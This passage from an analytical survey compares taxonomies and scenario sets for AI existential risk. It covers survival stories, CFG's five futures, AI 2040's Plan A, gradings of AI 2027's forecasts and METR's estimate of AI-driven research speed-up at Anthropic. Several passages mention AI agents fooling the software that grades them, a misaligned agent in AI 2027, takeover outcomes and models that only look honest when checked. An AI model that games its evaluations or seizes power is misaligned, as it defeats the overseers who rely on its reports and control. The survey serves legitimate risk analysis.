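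Cappelen and colleagues accept this as a fifth survival story and give a simple model of it. Suppose each superintelligence has a 30 percent chance of being aligned. If there is only one, humanity has a 30 percent chance of survival. If there are many and they bargain peacefully, about 30 percent of them will be aligned, and humanity survives with about 30 percent of the resources. The advantage of having many shrinks or disappears if the systems fight, if the misaligned ones can easily kill everyone, or if the aligned ones are weaker than the misaligned ones.

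Adding a class for "all other ways to survive" would make the taxonomy exhaustive, but Dung argues it wouldn't improve the estimate, because nobody can judge the probability of scenarios they haven't thought of. Since the method ignores unknown ways to survive, it gives an upper bound on the risk. Adding up the probabilities of particular disasters gives a lower bound, because it ignores unknown disasters. Dung recommends using both methods. If someone's list of disasters adds up to 10 percent but their survival stories leave a risk of 6 percent, at least one of the estimates is wrong.

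Cappelen and colleagues agree in principle but expect the overestimate to be small. They compare the estimate to guessing whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons for staying away, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter. The list may be incomplete, but the friend is unlikely to stay away for a reason that isn't on it. The comparison is less convincing for AI, because people know from experience why guests miss parties but have no experience of a species surviving superintelligence.

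The result is an upper bound only if the survival stories do save humanity. Vredenburgh questions this for the technical plateau, because fairly weak AI systems used throughout society could cause an accumulative catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues answer that any AI capable of causing extinction over hundreds of years is too powerful to count as a plateau. This makes a plateau safe by definition but much less likely. Anyone who thinks a plateau is likely because superintelligence seems impossible has overlooked slow disasters and therefore underestimates the risk.

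### Between survival and destruction

The second premise is very strong, since it says that extremely powerful AI will destroy humanity, not just that it might. A single possible future in which powerful AI leaves people alone would show that destruction isn't inevitable, but not that people are safe. The calculation uses probabilities of failure instead, so it doesn't require the premise to be true.

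The classification requires a clear line between survival and destruction. Cappelen and colleagues count permanent AI rule as survival if people keep a good deal of freedom in their personal lives, and describe this outcome as a mere loss of control. By Bostrom's definition, it could still be an existential catastrophe. Existential risk in the usual sense would therefore be at least as high as their figures for destruction. They invite readers to substitute other definitions. Someone who counts permanent disempowerment as destruction would mainly have to lower their estimate of the chance that alignment succeeds, since indifferent AI systems might take power without killing anyone.

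In one version of the alignment story, AI systems keep people in something like a wildlife refuge. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this doesn't count as survival on some definitions. It also doesn't meet their own definition if the people can't make meaningful choices.

Vredenburgh would also count as a catastrophe a future in which people survive but have terrible lives because AI systems have taken most of the resources. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that their definition omits this outcome, but consider it unlikely. They ask why AI systems that had reduced people to bare subsistence in competition for resources wouldn't go on to take the rest. One possible answer is that the systems might still need some human labour.

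### Its use of AI 2027

*AI Survival Stories* doesn't cite AI 2027 or any other scenario forecast, and neither do the four replies in the journal *Philosophy of AI* or the response to them. The journal published the paper in June 2025, two months after AI 2027 came out, but the paper was probably written before the scenario existed, because the file name of its diagram contains a date in October 2024. Its story about a city includes dates, but only as an illustration.

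Cappelen and colleagues deliberately leave aside how AI would destroy humanity, so the biological weapons and robot factories in AI 2027 would matter little to their classification. Their four survival stories do apply to the scenario's race ending, where each one fails. AI research accelerates instead of reaching a plateau, the US president rejects a treaty to pause it, and Agent-4 turns out to be misaligned. Oversight partly works, because the safety team detects the misalignment, but the committee votes to keep using the system.

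## Sets of scenarios: five possible futures and AI 2040

Cappelen and colleagues tried to cover nearly every way humanity could survive powerful AI. Policymakers often use a small, less complete set of contrasting futures, each described in detail. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, wrote five such futures for *Advanced AI: Possible Futures*. In 2026 the team behind AI 2027 published AI 2040, which describes several responses to the same situation and recommends one.

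### Five futures with ten endings

CFG's *The future of AI* describes five scenarios, each of which splits into two endings. The scenarios differ mainly on two questions. One is whether AI speeds up AI research until general-purpose agents can work on their own, or progress levels off and leaves narrower tools. The other is whether a single actor dominates advanced AI or many compete. These answers give only four combinations, so at least two of the scenarios must differ in some other way.

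In *Plateau*, developers run short of good training data, and AI agents learn to fool the software that grades them instead of mastering their tasks. Investors lose patience. In early 2027 the leading company, FrontierAI, bets on one last giant training run, and the two endings depend on the result:

- In "A bright winter", the run brings only modest gains. AI shares crash, but people go on using coding assistants and diagnostic tools, and most have time to adapt.
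- In "Decentralised mayhem", the run succeeds. A competitor releases a similar model for anyone to download, with built-in protection against malicious retraining. A research group breaks the protection in December 2027, and criminals use the model to attack shops, delivery networks and local governments. Governments then ban the publication of large models, but nobody can recall the copies already online.

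In *Big AI*, a few companies sell assistants that people come to rely on for planning, writing and companionship. In one ending, the economy grows strongly, but workers and ethics are neglected. In the other, "Silicon blackmail", a handful of companies control AI so completely that even governments can't challenge them. The set also covers geopolitical competition and, at the opposite extreme from *Plateau*, a rapid takeoff in which AI systems improve themselves.

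Neither ending of *Plateau* is an existential catastrophe. The hackers do great damage, but by 2029 society has settled into constant vigilance. "Silicon blackmail" could be an existential catastrophe if the companies' power were permanent.

Misalignment poses the most risk in the scenarios where AI automates its own research. CFG describes misaligned advanced AI as "an existentially dangerous event" but considers alignment less critical without automated research, because AI systems are then less likely to become highly capable. An existential catastrophe is therefore most plausible in the rapid takeoff. It is also possible in an arms race between the United States and China, since CFG assumes that only automated research would start such a race.

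### From 512 combinations to a handful

CFG began with 25 factors that could shape the future of AI and kept nine. It dropped those that were mainly causes or effects of others, such as job losses, which depend on how much AI can do by itself. It then turned the nine into yes-or-no questions:

- Can AI agents reliably carry out common mental tasks with more than five steps?
- Can AI make AI research at least three times faster?
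- Do safeguards prevent large-scale misuse?
- Does anyone know how to align AI systems too advanced for humans to evaluate?
- Is the leading American developer less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one?
- Is one developer at least a year ahead of all the others?
- Can the public download a model trained with more than 10²⁷ calculations?
- Are the American and Chinese governments both running huge projects to win an AI race?
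- Have at least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, made a binding agreement to restrict the most powerful models?

Nine such questions have 2⁹ = 512 possible sets of answers. At this stage CFG had a taxonomy, since every future gives exactly one set of answers. It then discarded combinations that it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and gives four examples:

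- An arms race without automated research is unrealistic, since governments would not see AI as urgent enough.
- If AI can't automate research, it matters little whether anyone can align very advanced systems.
- One developer can't be a year ahead of everyone while the American lead over China is under a year, unless an international agreement coordinates development.
- Powerful downloadable models might cause no large-scale misuse, but CFG wanted to concentrate on cases where they do.

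These four rules leave 210 combinations, which CFG grouped into about ten types using its own judgement and advice from outside experts.

CFG's rule about downloadable models leaves out the harmless case because misuse matters more to policymakers, "not because it is unlikely". A set of scenarios only samples the possibilities, so it can omit a case that a taxonomy would need in order to be exhaustive. Scenarios in a set may also overlap. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office, GO-Science, combines six uncertainties into five scenarios and says they are not mutually exclusive, because the real future will include elements of each.

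The share of scenarios in a set that end in catastrophe is therefore not the probability of catastrophe. A set is more useful for finding where a policy fails. An early ban on publishing large models might have prevented "Decentralised mayhem", but a broad ban could do harm in "A bright winter", where free models keep prices low. A policy that does well in all five scenarios could still fail in a future that CFG left out.

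CFG worked on its scenarios from August 2024 to April 2025, the month AI 2027 came out. It lists Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* among four works that inspired its method, and says the post gave early hints about which factors to track, such as the supply of computing power. While drafting, CFG also got informal feedback from other scenario projects, including AI 2027, but it does not say what it changed as a result. Because of these links, similarities between CFG's scenarios and AI 2027 aren't independent evidence that either is right.

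### AI 2040's main path

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* appeared on 9 July 2026. Larsen led the work, with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Dean among his five co-authors. They describe its main path, Plan A, as "a recommendation, not a prediction". Without the plan, superintelligence would arrive in 2030. In Plan A, the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040.

The scenario's authors recommend Plan A, but they also predict what would happen if governments carried it out, as *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) explains. In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, adds that it assumes the United States makes only good decisions but has other countries follow their own interests and cheat when that benefits them.

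| Year | What happens in Plan A |
|---|---|
| 2027 | Congress passes a transparency law that changes little |
| 2028 | AI is the biggest issue in the presidential election |
| 2029 | The US proposes a deal and China accepts. Both declare their AI chips, pause training and admit inspectors, and most other countries join |
| 2030 | AI research restarts under shared rules |
| 2032 | The economy grows by about 50 percent in a year |
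| 2035 | AI matches the top human experts in every field, and developers stop making it more capable |
| 2040 | Regulators relax the limits, and development of superintelligence resumes |

The deal doesn't require the two governments to trust each other. Few companies design advanced AI chips and few factories make them, so inspectors can track new chips from the factory. Most existing chips are in data centres too large and power-hungry to hide. Monitoring devices confirm that data centres are running existing models and not training new ones. Within a year, each government is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 percent of AI computing power. Alexander puts the hidden share at 1.5 percent and says the team calculated that a secret project of that size would need more than a decade to start an intelligence explosion.

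When research restarts, it follows four principles. Developers slow down whenever safety requires it. They publish almost all their research, so outsiders can check which values they are training into their systems. Companies in many countries catch up with the leaders, which prevents a monopoly. Finally, progress has to be reversible.

Reversibility matters because the world keeps building data centres during the slowdown. If the deal collapsed, a new race would start with perhaps ten or a hundred times as much computing power as before. The proposed solution is "mutually assured compute destruction", in which China builds its new data centres in Canada and the United States builds its new ones in Mongolia, where the rival could easily destroy them. A country that broke the deal would lose its new chips, but the attack wouldn't have to kill anyone.

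From 2035, huge numbers of expert-level AI systems work on alignment inside guarded data centres, while AI systems from other companies and countries monitor them. Most people lose their jobs, and fees on computing power and robots fund a generous income for every American adult. By 2040 the researchers trust the best systems enough to hand over a growing share of institutions and equipment to them.

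### The other branches

The scenario also describes what might happen if the president chose differently in 2029. In a supplement, Lifland estimated how each plan would turn out if the United States attempted it starting in early 2029. The last column gives the range of five authors' estimates, as Hamamoto reports them.

| Plan | What the United States does | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Chance of a great future | Chance that it happens |
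|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Makes a verified deal to slow down | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B | Sabotages Chinese AI and uses the larger lead for safety | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+ | Buys time with domestic regulation | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C | Relies on the leading company to spend some of its lead on safety | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D | Races at almost full speed | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

Plan S, an indefinite halt to the development of more capable AI, has no row because Lifland didn't estimate its results. He counts its probability under "Other", which also covers responses that the scenario doesn't describe.

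By these estimates, the most likely plan is also the most dangerous, with a 75 percent chance of an AI takeover. Lifland has little confidence in the exact figures but is confident that Plan A is much better than Plans B to D. Because he helped write Plan A, the table is more an explanation of the recommendation than evidence for it. In 80,000 Hours' podcast interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20 percent. He also gave a roughly 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even with Plan A, which he compared to playing Russian roulette with everyone.

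In Plan B, one of the bad branches, the president merges the major American AI companies into one project and offers access to countries that follow its rules. Other governments ask how they can check that the United States is following the rules too, and get no satisfactory answer. Cyberattacks lead to physical sabotage, and by 2031 the president must choose between handing power to AI systems that may not be safe and escalating towards war.

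These shorter branches are less definite than AI 2027's race ending. One author, answering readers of the AI Futures Project's announcement, said he had deliberately let them trail off without a specific outcome. The branches illustrate how each plan could go wrong but don't show the full sequence from a decision to an existential catastrophe.

### Testing a policy by writing a scenario

The team wrote Plan A as a story partly to test it. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* describes the method. Someone with a policy proposal tries to write a detailed, plausible scenario in which the proposal improves the world, asking at every step what would happen next. If they can't, the proposal probably has a serious flaw.

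Writing the scenario changed Plan A by turning a vague requirement, "verify the deal", into work that has to start years beforehand. The plan was for the United States and China to agree on a pause before either had a superhuman coder. While this part was being written, it became clear that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology for checking compliance, much of which didn't exist. The scenario was revised to include an emergency programme to develop that technology earlier in the story.

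They also apply the method to a proposal that AI companies should pay for the harm they cause. In AI 2027, a liability law might have stopped some risky product releases, but it would have done little to settle whether OpenBrain should keep using Agent-4. They accept that the law could still help against other dangers, such as misuse.

CFG's set lets a policymaker try one policy in several futures, whereas scenario scrutiny follows one plan through a single future in detail. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that a policy can pass this test and still not be good, and compares a scenario to the blueprint a builder submits when bidding for a contract. Writing a story in detail can also make its events seem more likely than they are, so the team recommends policies that would work in many other futures too.

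Plan A doesn't fully meet the method's own standard. Scenario writers are supposed to check whether every actor is following its incentives, but Plan A exempts the American government by assuming that it chooses well. Plan A gives much more scrutiny to whether China would cheat than to whether a president would propose the deal or Congress would keep to it. Richard Ngo, who commented on drafts, objected that readers can't easily tell which parts are goals and which are meant to be realistic. Larsen replied by pointing to a supplement that separates the two.

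### Would the treaty happen, and would it last?

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected the most common objections in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. Many critics think China would refuse. One argues that China might accept equality with the United States but not a deal that kept it permanently behind. Another argues that the United States would insist on staying ahead. If both are right, no deal would satisfy both governments.

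Alexander reports the authors' answer that China has similar worries about social disruption and losing control of AI, and that an enforced tie would improve its position because it is behind. This gives China a good reason to sign, but it also gives Americans who expect to win a reason not to. The authors respond that winning a race to build uncontrollable AI would be worth little.

In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo says he expects Plan A to need continuous cooperation more than a single treaty. He compares this to the Second World War, when American and Soviet officials coordinated constantly even though the Soviet Union was spying on the American atomic bomb project. This shows that rivals can work together without trust. However, both countries were already fighting Germany, whereas governments still disagree about whether superintelligence is a threat at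 all.

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that if the deal collapsed, the extra computing power would make the new race faster and more dangerous. Someone who thinks the present course is 99 percent likely to end in extinction has little to lose if the deal fails. But if the risk without a deal is 10 percent, because a shortage of computing power would prevent an intelligence explosion, a failed deal could make it much higher. Mutually assured compute destruction is meant to solve this problem, but it works only if governments would destroy the data centres in a crisis.

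### The plan still ends in superintelligence

According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the team thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, praised the scenario but doubted that Plan A would work as written. He expects people working with AI systems on alignment to settle on wrong answers and then press ahead. He prefers Plan S, and thinks the best thing about attempting Plan A is that it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to stop.

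AI 2040 takes Plan S seriously, and one of its authors told a reader that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A". But AI 2040 argues that a long halt would be unstable and hard to get governments to accept. Arms control agreements between the United States and Russia lasted a few decades before they lapsed, and by Alexander's count the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Better chips and algorithms would also make dangerous AI easier to build in secret during the halt. Plan A therefore uses its pause to try to solve alignment with the help of expert-level AI, and the pause can continue if the problem remains unsolved in 2040.

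Another reader argued that publishing all research could spread an algorithm efficient enough to run superintelligence on ordinary hardware, which inspectors could not monitor. He wanted to restrict publication, as governments do with nuclear weapons research. An author replied that Plan A already tries to slow algorithmic progress, and that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. A commenter added that if only the two governments knew such an algorithm, each could run it in secret and break the deal undetected.

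Even if everything goes well, the handover in 2040 eventually leaves humans unable to shut the AI systems down. Alexander explains that people would still decide everyday policy, while aligned AI would control matters such as nuclear weapons and could refuse an order to launch them. Under the definition in the EU's code of practice, this would still be a loss of control, even though people had chosen it. It would be an existential catastrophe only if the researchers were wrong about the systems' goals, and by then nobody could correct the mistake.

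## How AI 2027's forecasts have held up

AI 2027 is a prediction, unlike Plan A, and the dates of its first year and a half have now passed. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026), written by two of the scenario's authors, compared the events of 2025 with the story and found that measurable quantities were moving at about 65 percent of the predicted speed. By November 2026 their team had concluded that AI was speeding up AI research earlier than in the story.

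### How the authors graded themselves

Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated a "pace of progress" multiplier for each measurable prediction. A multiplier of 1 means that reality is on schedule, and 0.5 means that it is moving half as fast as predicted. As a rough example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when AI 2027 came out in April 2025. In the story, valuations reach $500 billion in June, but OpenAI's did not reach that level until October. The rise took six months instead of two, which gives a multiplier of about a third.

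Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged the results within each category before combining the categories, which gave 58 to 66 percent. Combining all 15 without grouping them gives a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. They prefer the lower figures because they are less uncertain about the supply of computing power than about what AI can do with it. Their choice is reasonable, but it changes the result by ten to twenty points.

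In AI 2027, the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence fills the year 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65 percent of that pace, it would run from 32 to 51 months after publication, or from December 2027 to July 2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo then allowed for slower growth in computing power and research staff, and estimated that the takeoff would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

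In July 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note raising the overall figure to about 75 percent. In August a fuller regrading, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), put the pace at 70 to 90 percent, depending on the measures and the method of averaging. It left out some old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, which had been among the worst misses, so part of the improvement may come from grading a different set of predictions.

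### What came true and what didn't

The table combines results from both gradings.

| | AI 2027 | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading US company's lead over its US rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| China's distance behind the best US models in mid-2026 | About 6 months | About 7 months |
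| Chinese government merges the country's AI projects in mid-2026 | Yes | No sign of it |

AI 2027 correctly predicted that in 2025 companies would advertise agents as personal assistants, few people would use them, and specialised coding agents would begin to change programmers' work. Its forecast of public attention was wrong. Lifland and colleagues call this their biggest error, though they suspect they chose a poor survey to measure attention.

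The result for coding depends on which of two forecast curves is used. The length of coding tasks that AI can complete was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the team's timeline model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on a graph the team shared at launch, which contained an error.

The Chinese government's inaction matters more to the plot than the benchmark scores. In the story, OpenBrain finds it so hard to slow down because China has nationalised its AI research and stolen a model. A race could still develop without either, and the race among American companies is closer than AI 2027 predicted, but the committee would hear different arguments.

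Everything from January 2027 onwards is untested, including whether a system like Agent-4 would develop goals of its own, whether its developer would notice, and whether a misaligned superintelligence would kill people. The gradings provide little evidence about alignment. They cover a passage on how developers train a model to follow a written Spec, which Lifland and Kokotajlo call an easy prediction because it was already true when they published it. They do not judge whether such training makes a model honest or only teaches it to look honest when someone can check. The revenue forecast would have come true whether or not the models were aligned, so its success is not evidence for the race ending. The slowdown ending is even harder to test because it is a conditional forecast.

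### Later dates, then earlier ones

The slow pace did not surprise the authors as much as the title might suggest. At publication, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* described the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that the team thought slower progress much more likely than faster progress. Their actual forecasts are for several different milestones:

- **Automated Coder:** an AI company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This is slightly easier to reach than the superhuman coder of the original scenario.
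- **Superhuman AI Researcher:** a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the best human researchers in the world without any AI.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI):** AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The team uses this as its definition of AGI.

The dates below are medians, except in the last row.

| Forecast made in | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
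|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably in 2027 | Probably in 2027 |

Several newspapers reported in January 2026 that the authors had postponed their predicted date for the end of humanity. The AI Futures Project objected in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) that the articles compared an old most likely year with a new median. The objection is fair, but Kokotajlo's median had still moved later by more than two years. Lifland moved his partly because of corrections to the timeline model and a METR experiment in which open-source programmers took longer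 over their tasks when they could use AI.

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) then moved the dates earlier again in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, citing new models that could complete longer coding tasks. Kokotajlo now thought that the task length was doubling every four months instead of every five and a half. He also lowered his estimate of the task length required for an Automated Coder from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At one doubling every four months, that second change alone makes the date about six months earlier.

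In August the team added two methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on how much AI speeds up programmers. For the second, Kokotajlo's central guesses were that AI had doubled programmers' speed, that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a speed 20 times normal. On those guesses, the gain would grow from 1 to 19 in a little over four doublings, or 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

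The calculation's weak point is its starting value. The evidence ranged from METR's lowest estimate of 1.04 times normal speed to 4 times in Anthropic's survey of its own staff. The calculation gives spring 2030 with the low figure and September 2027 with the high one.

### The attack on the timeline model

Critics had questioned the mathematics behind the original dates long before these revisions. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the blogger and computational physicist titotal (2025) examined the code of the timelines supplement and called its structure "highly questionable".

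The main target was a curve to which the forecasters gave a probability of about 40 percent. It starts with AI that can complete 15-minute tasks and a first doubling that takes 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. Adding up infinitely many doublings gives

4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months.

The curve reaches tasks of infinite length in under four years, whatever task length it starts from and whatever length a superhuman coder must handle. When a Reddit user changed the starting length to 15 nanoseconds, the model's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

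The forecasters had fixed the figure at 10 percent, with no uncertainty range. titotal also doubted that their argument from human experience holds for language models, which learn from examples and have far fewer examples of long projects than of short ones.

Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before it appeared and agreed to drop one of the supplement's arguments. In a joint reply, he and Kokotajlo conceded several mistakes and paid titotal a $500 reward for finding them. They kept their main conclusion that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. They also defended using judgement to estimate important factors for which no data exist, arguing that leaving those factors out would make the model worse.

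The good result for coding tasks since then doesn't settle the dispute, because the first two doublings take 8.55 months on the disputed curve and 9 months at a constant pace, a difference too small to see in the data. The team has since moved some way towards titotal's position. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues wrote that their reliance on task length had "huge weaknesses", because nobody knows what length amounts to an Automated Coder and people disagree strongly about whether the trend speeds up.

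### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) changed the team's forecasts more than any other evidence in November. The evaluator's staff spent eleven weeks studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and development (R&D). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test results, computing power and staffing.

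METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

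METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models was not the explanation.

Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind the estimate because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, with the aim of "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to rely partly on trust in METR, which had the right to disclose when its findings depended on redacted material and did so.

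### Ahead of the story and behind it

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from METR's figures that AI alone had sped up progress to 1.7 times its earlier rate. A simple version of the calculation takes 80 percent of the extra speed on the index, 0.9, and adds it to 1, which gives 1.72. They estimated that this put reality five months ahead of AI 2027, which reaches the same acceleration around April 2027.

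The size of the lead is uncertain. AI 2027's research multipliers cover only algorithms, which account for about half of progress, so an overall speedup of 1.7 times corresponds to a multiplier of about 2.4. The story's multiplier is 1.9 at the end of 2026 and 3 in January 2027, so on this cruder comparison, real progress is only a month or two ahead of the story. If Anthropic's progress had sped up by 1.3 times, at the low end of what METR considered unsurprising, the multiplier would be about 1.5, and real progress would be well behind the story, which reaches that level in early 2026.

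A five-month lead over the scenario is compatible with progress at 75 percent of the scenario's pace, because the two figures measure different things. The 75 percent figure combines many measures of progress since 2025, including revenue, valuations and computing power, while the five-month lead concerns one cause of progress at one company at one moment.

The team revised its estimate of AI's contribution to research, which was much further behind schedule than the other measures in August but ahead of schedule by November. Either AI's contribution rose extremely quickly or the August estimate was too low. Even Kokotajlo, who made the most aggressive forecast in August, had given less than a 4 percent chance of an AI-driven speed of 1.7 or more by November.

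All the authors of the November update now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher at some point in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development down much. They give TED-AI a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028. They tried several methods:

- Extending the recent growth in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing worthwhile experiments, gives July or September 2027.
- Extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated gives late 2027.
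- Extending the speed-ups that staff report gives mid-2028.
- Keeping only those runs of the team's full model that match the 1.7 figure gives a median of February 2027.

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all draw on METR's report or on Anthropic's accounts of its own work. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and they warned that the modelling might contain errors.

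### Whether faster research means superintelligence

If AI has nearly doubled the speed of progress, it must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so they would have to improve about two to three times as fast as before. Finding them takes both researchers and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, tripling the output with the same computing power requires nine times as much labour. Ideas also become harder to find, so Cotra estimates a speed-up of perhaps 10 times for researchers. Anthropic's staff informally reported 12 times.

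Estimates of what people would give up to keep AI cast doubt on such numbers. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, calculates that if AI made researchers even seven times faster, Anthropic should prefer losing 98 percent of them to losing its best models. OpenAI asked its researchers about a similar trade, and the median respondent would give up 40 percent of their team's staff to keep the newest AI instead of going back to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli infers from the survey a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. This probably understates AI's total effect, since GPT-5.2 is itself useful. The survey also didn't cover Anthropic's researchers.

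Tadepalli also suggests that faster growth in the computing power used for experiments could explain the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in experiment compute. If experiment compute had grown at twice its usual rate, overall progress would be about 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI. A company whose researchers became more productive would have good reason to give them more computing power, so the two effects probably occur together.

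The most important objection accepts that AI may soon automate AI research, but holds that a Superhuman AI Researcher might still fall far short of TED-AI, because becoming an expert in other fields could require data that AI companies can't collect quickly. METR's report covers progress on well-specified tasks at an AI company, so it can't show whether this obstacle exists, and it gives people who already expected the obstacle no reason to change their minds. In AI 2027, the step from automated research to superintelligence takes only months, and both endings depend on it.

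Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, takes a position between those of Tadepalli and the AI Futures Project. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent, but would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down.

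## How the taxonomies compare and what each takes from AI 2027

Whether superintelligence arrives in 2027 or 2037 makes almost no difference to the taxonomies of AI risk. Three of the taxonomies compared below use AI 2027 by name, but all three would have the same classes without it. The scenario is still a good test case because its endings are detailed enough to classify, and the resulting classifications often conflict.

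### The schemes side by side

One older scheme belongs in the comparison because it has a class for small groups that seize power. *Classifying sources of AI x-risk*, a forum post that other writers were already linking to in June 2023, distinguishes four sources of existential risk ("x-risk"):

- Misaligned AI systems seek power and permanently disempower humanity.
- AI worsens another source of existential risk, by making possible either a lasting dystopia or a technology that causes extinction or permanent collapse.
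- AI worsens a risk factor such as war or unreliable information, which leaves humanity less able to deal with other dangers.
- Powerful AI systems come into conflict and threaten to create suffering digital minds.

The dystopias include "stable totalitarianism", in which a small group uses AI to subjugate everyone else for a long time.

| Scheme | Sorts by | Classes | Exhaustive? | Mutually exclusive? | Outcomes covered | Use of AI 2027 |
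|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Type of cause | 4 | Not guaranteed | No | Catastrophe, up to extinction | None (earlier) |
| *Classifying sources of AI x-risk* | Source of risk | 4 | Not guaranteed | Partly | Existential catastrophe | None (earlier) |
| Critch and Russell | What the creators expected and intended | 6 | Yes | Yes, if every question has a definite answer | Any harm to a whole society | None (earlier) |
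| Kasirzadeh | How the catastrophe builds up | 2 | No | No | Extinction or irreversible collapse | None (earlier) |
| Critch and Tsimerman | Who intended to kill | 5 | Yes, for killings | Yes, by taking the first class that fits | Omnicide | Listed |
| Grey and Segerie | Cause and severity | 3 × 3 | No | No | Any harm, from local to existential | Retold |
| Chin | Seven features of a risk | 192 combinations | In principle | Only if every value is fixed | Catastrophe | Not named |
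| Stix and colleagues | Cost in dollars | 3 | Only for harm with a price | Yes | Any harm with a price, up to extinction | Coded as data |
| Cappelen and colleagues | Why humanity survives | 4 | No | No | Survival or destruction | None |
| CFG | AI progress and who controls it | 5 scenarios | No | Not required | Good and bad futures | Feedback from its team |
| AI 2040 | How the United States responds | 6 plans | Only with an "Other" class | No | From AI takeover to a great future | Same team |

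Kulveit and colleagues are missing from the table because they describe a single pathway, gradual disempowerment, and do not divide risks into classes.

The omnicide taxonomy covers every scenario in which almost all humans are killed, but it has no class for a permanent dictatorship. Critch and Russell's six types and Chin's seven dimensions can classify every existential catastrophe that AI could cause, but neither scheme distinguishes such a catastrophe from a much smaller one. Grey and Segerie make that distinction, but their three causes do not cover every case.

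### Classifying the two endings

Stix and colleagues charted the race ending themselves. The other entries in the next table apply each scheme's definitions to the story.

| Scheme | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Rogue AIs and AI race | No clear class, or malicious use if someone seizes power |
| *Classifying sources of AI x-risk* | Misaligned power-seeking AI | Possibly a lasting dystopia |
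| Critch and Russell | Type 3 or 4, possibly 1 or 5 | Type 3 or 4 for China's loss of control, Type 5 or 6 if the committee seizes power |
| Kasirzadeh | Decisive | Neither type |
| Critch and Tsimerman | Intentional omnicide by AI | Outside the scheme |
| Grey and Segerie | Misalignment, existential | Systemic risk, existential if permanent |
| Chin | Competent and externalized, with other values open to dispute | Intentional and competent if the committee seizes power |
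| Stix and colleagues | Strict loss of control | Outside the scheme |
| Cappelen and colleagues | All four survival stories fail | Survival through alignment, with help from oversight |
| CFG | Rapid takeoff combined with an arms race | The same, but with alignment solved |
| AI 2040 | Plan D | A mixture of Plans B and C |

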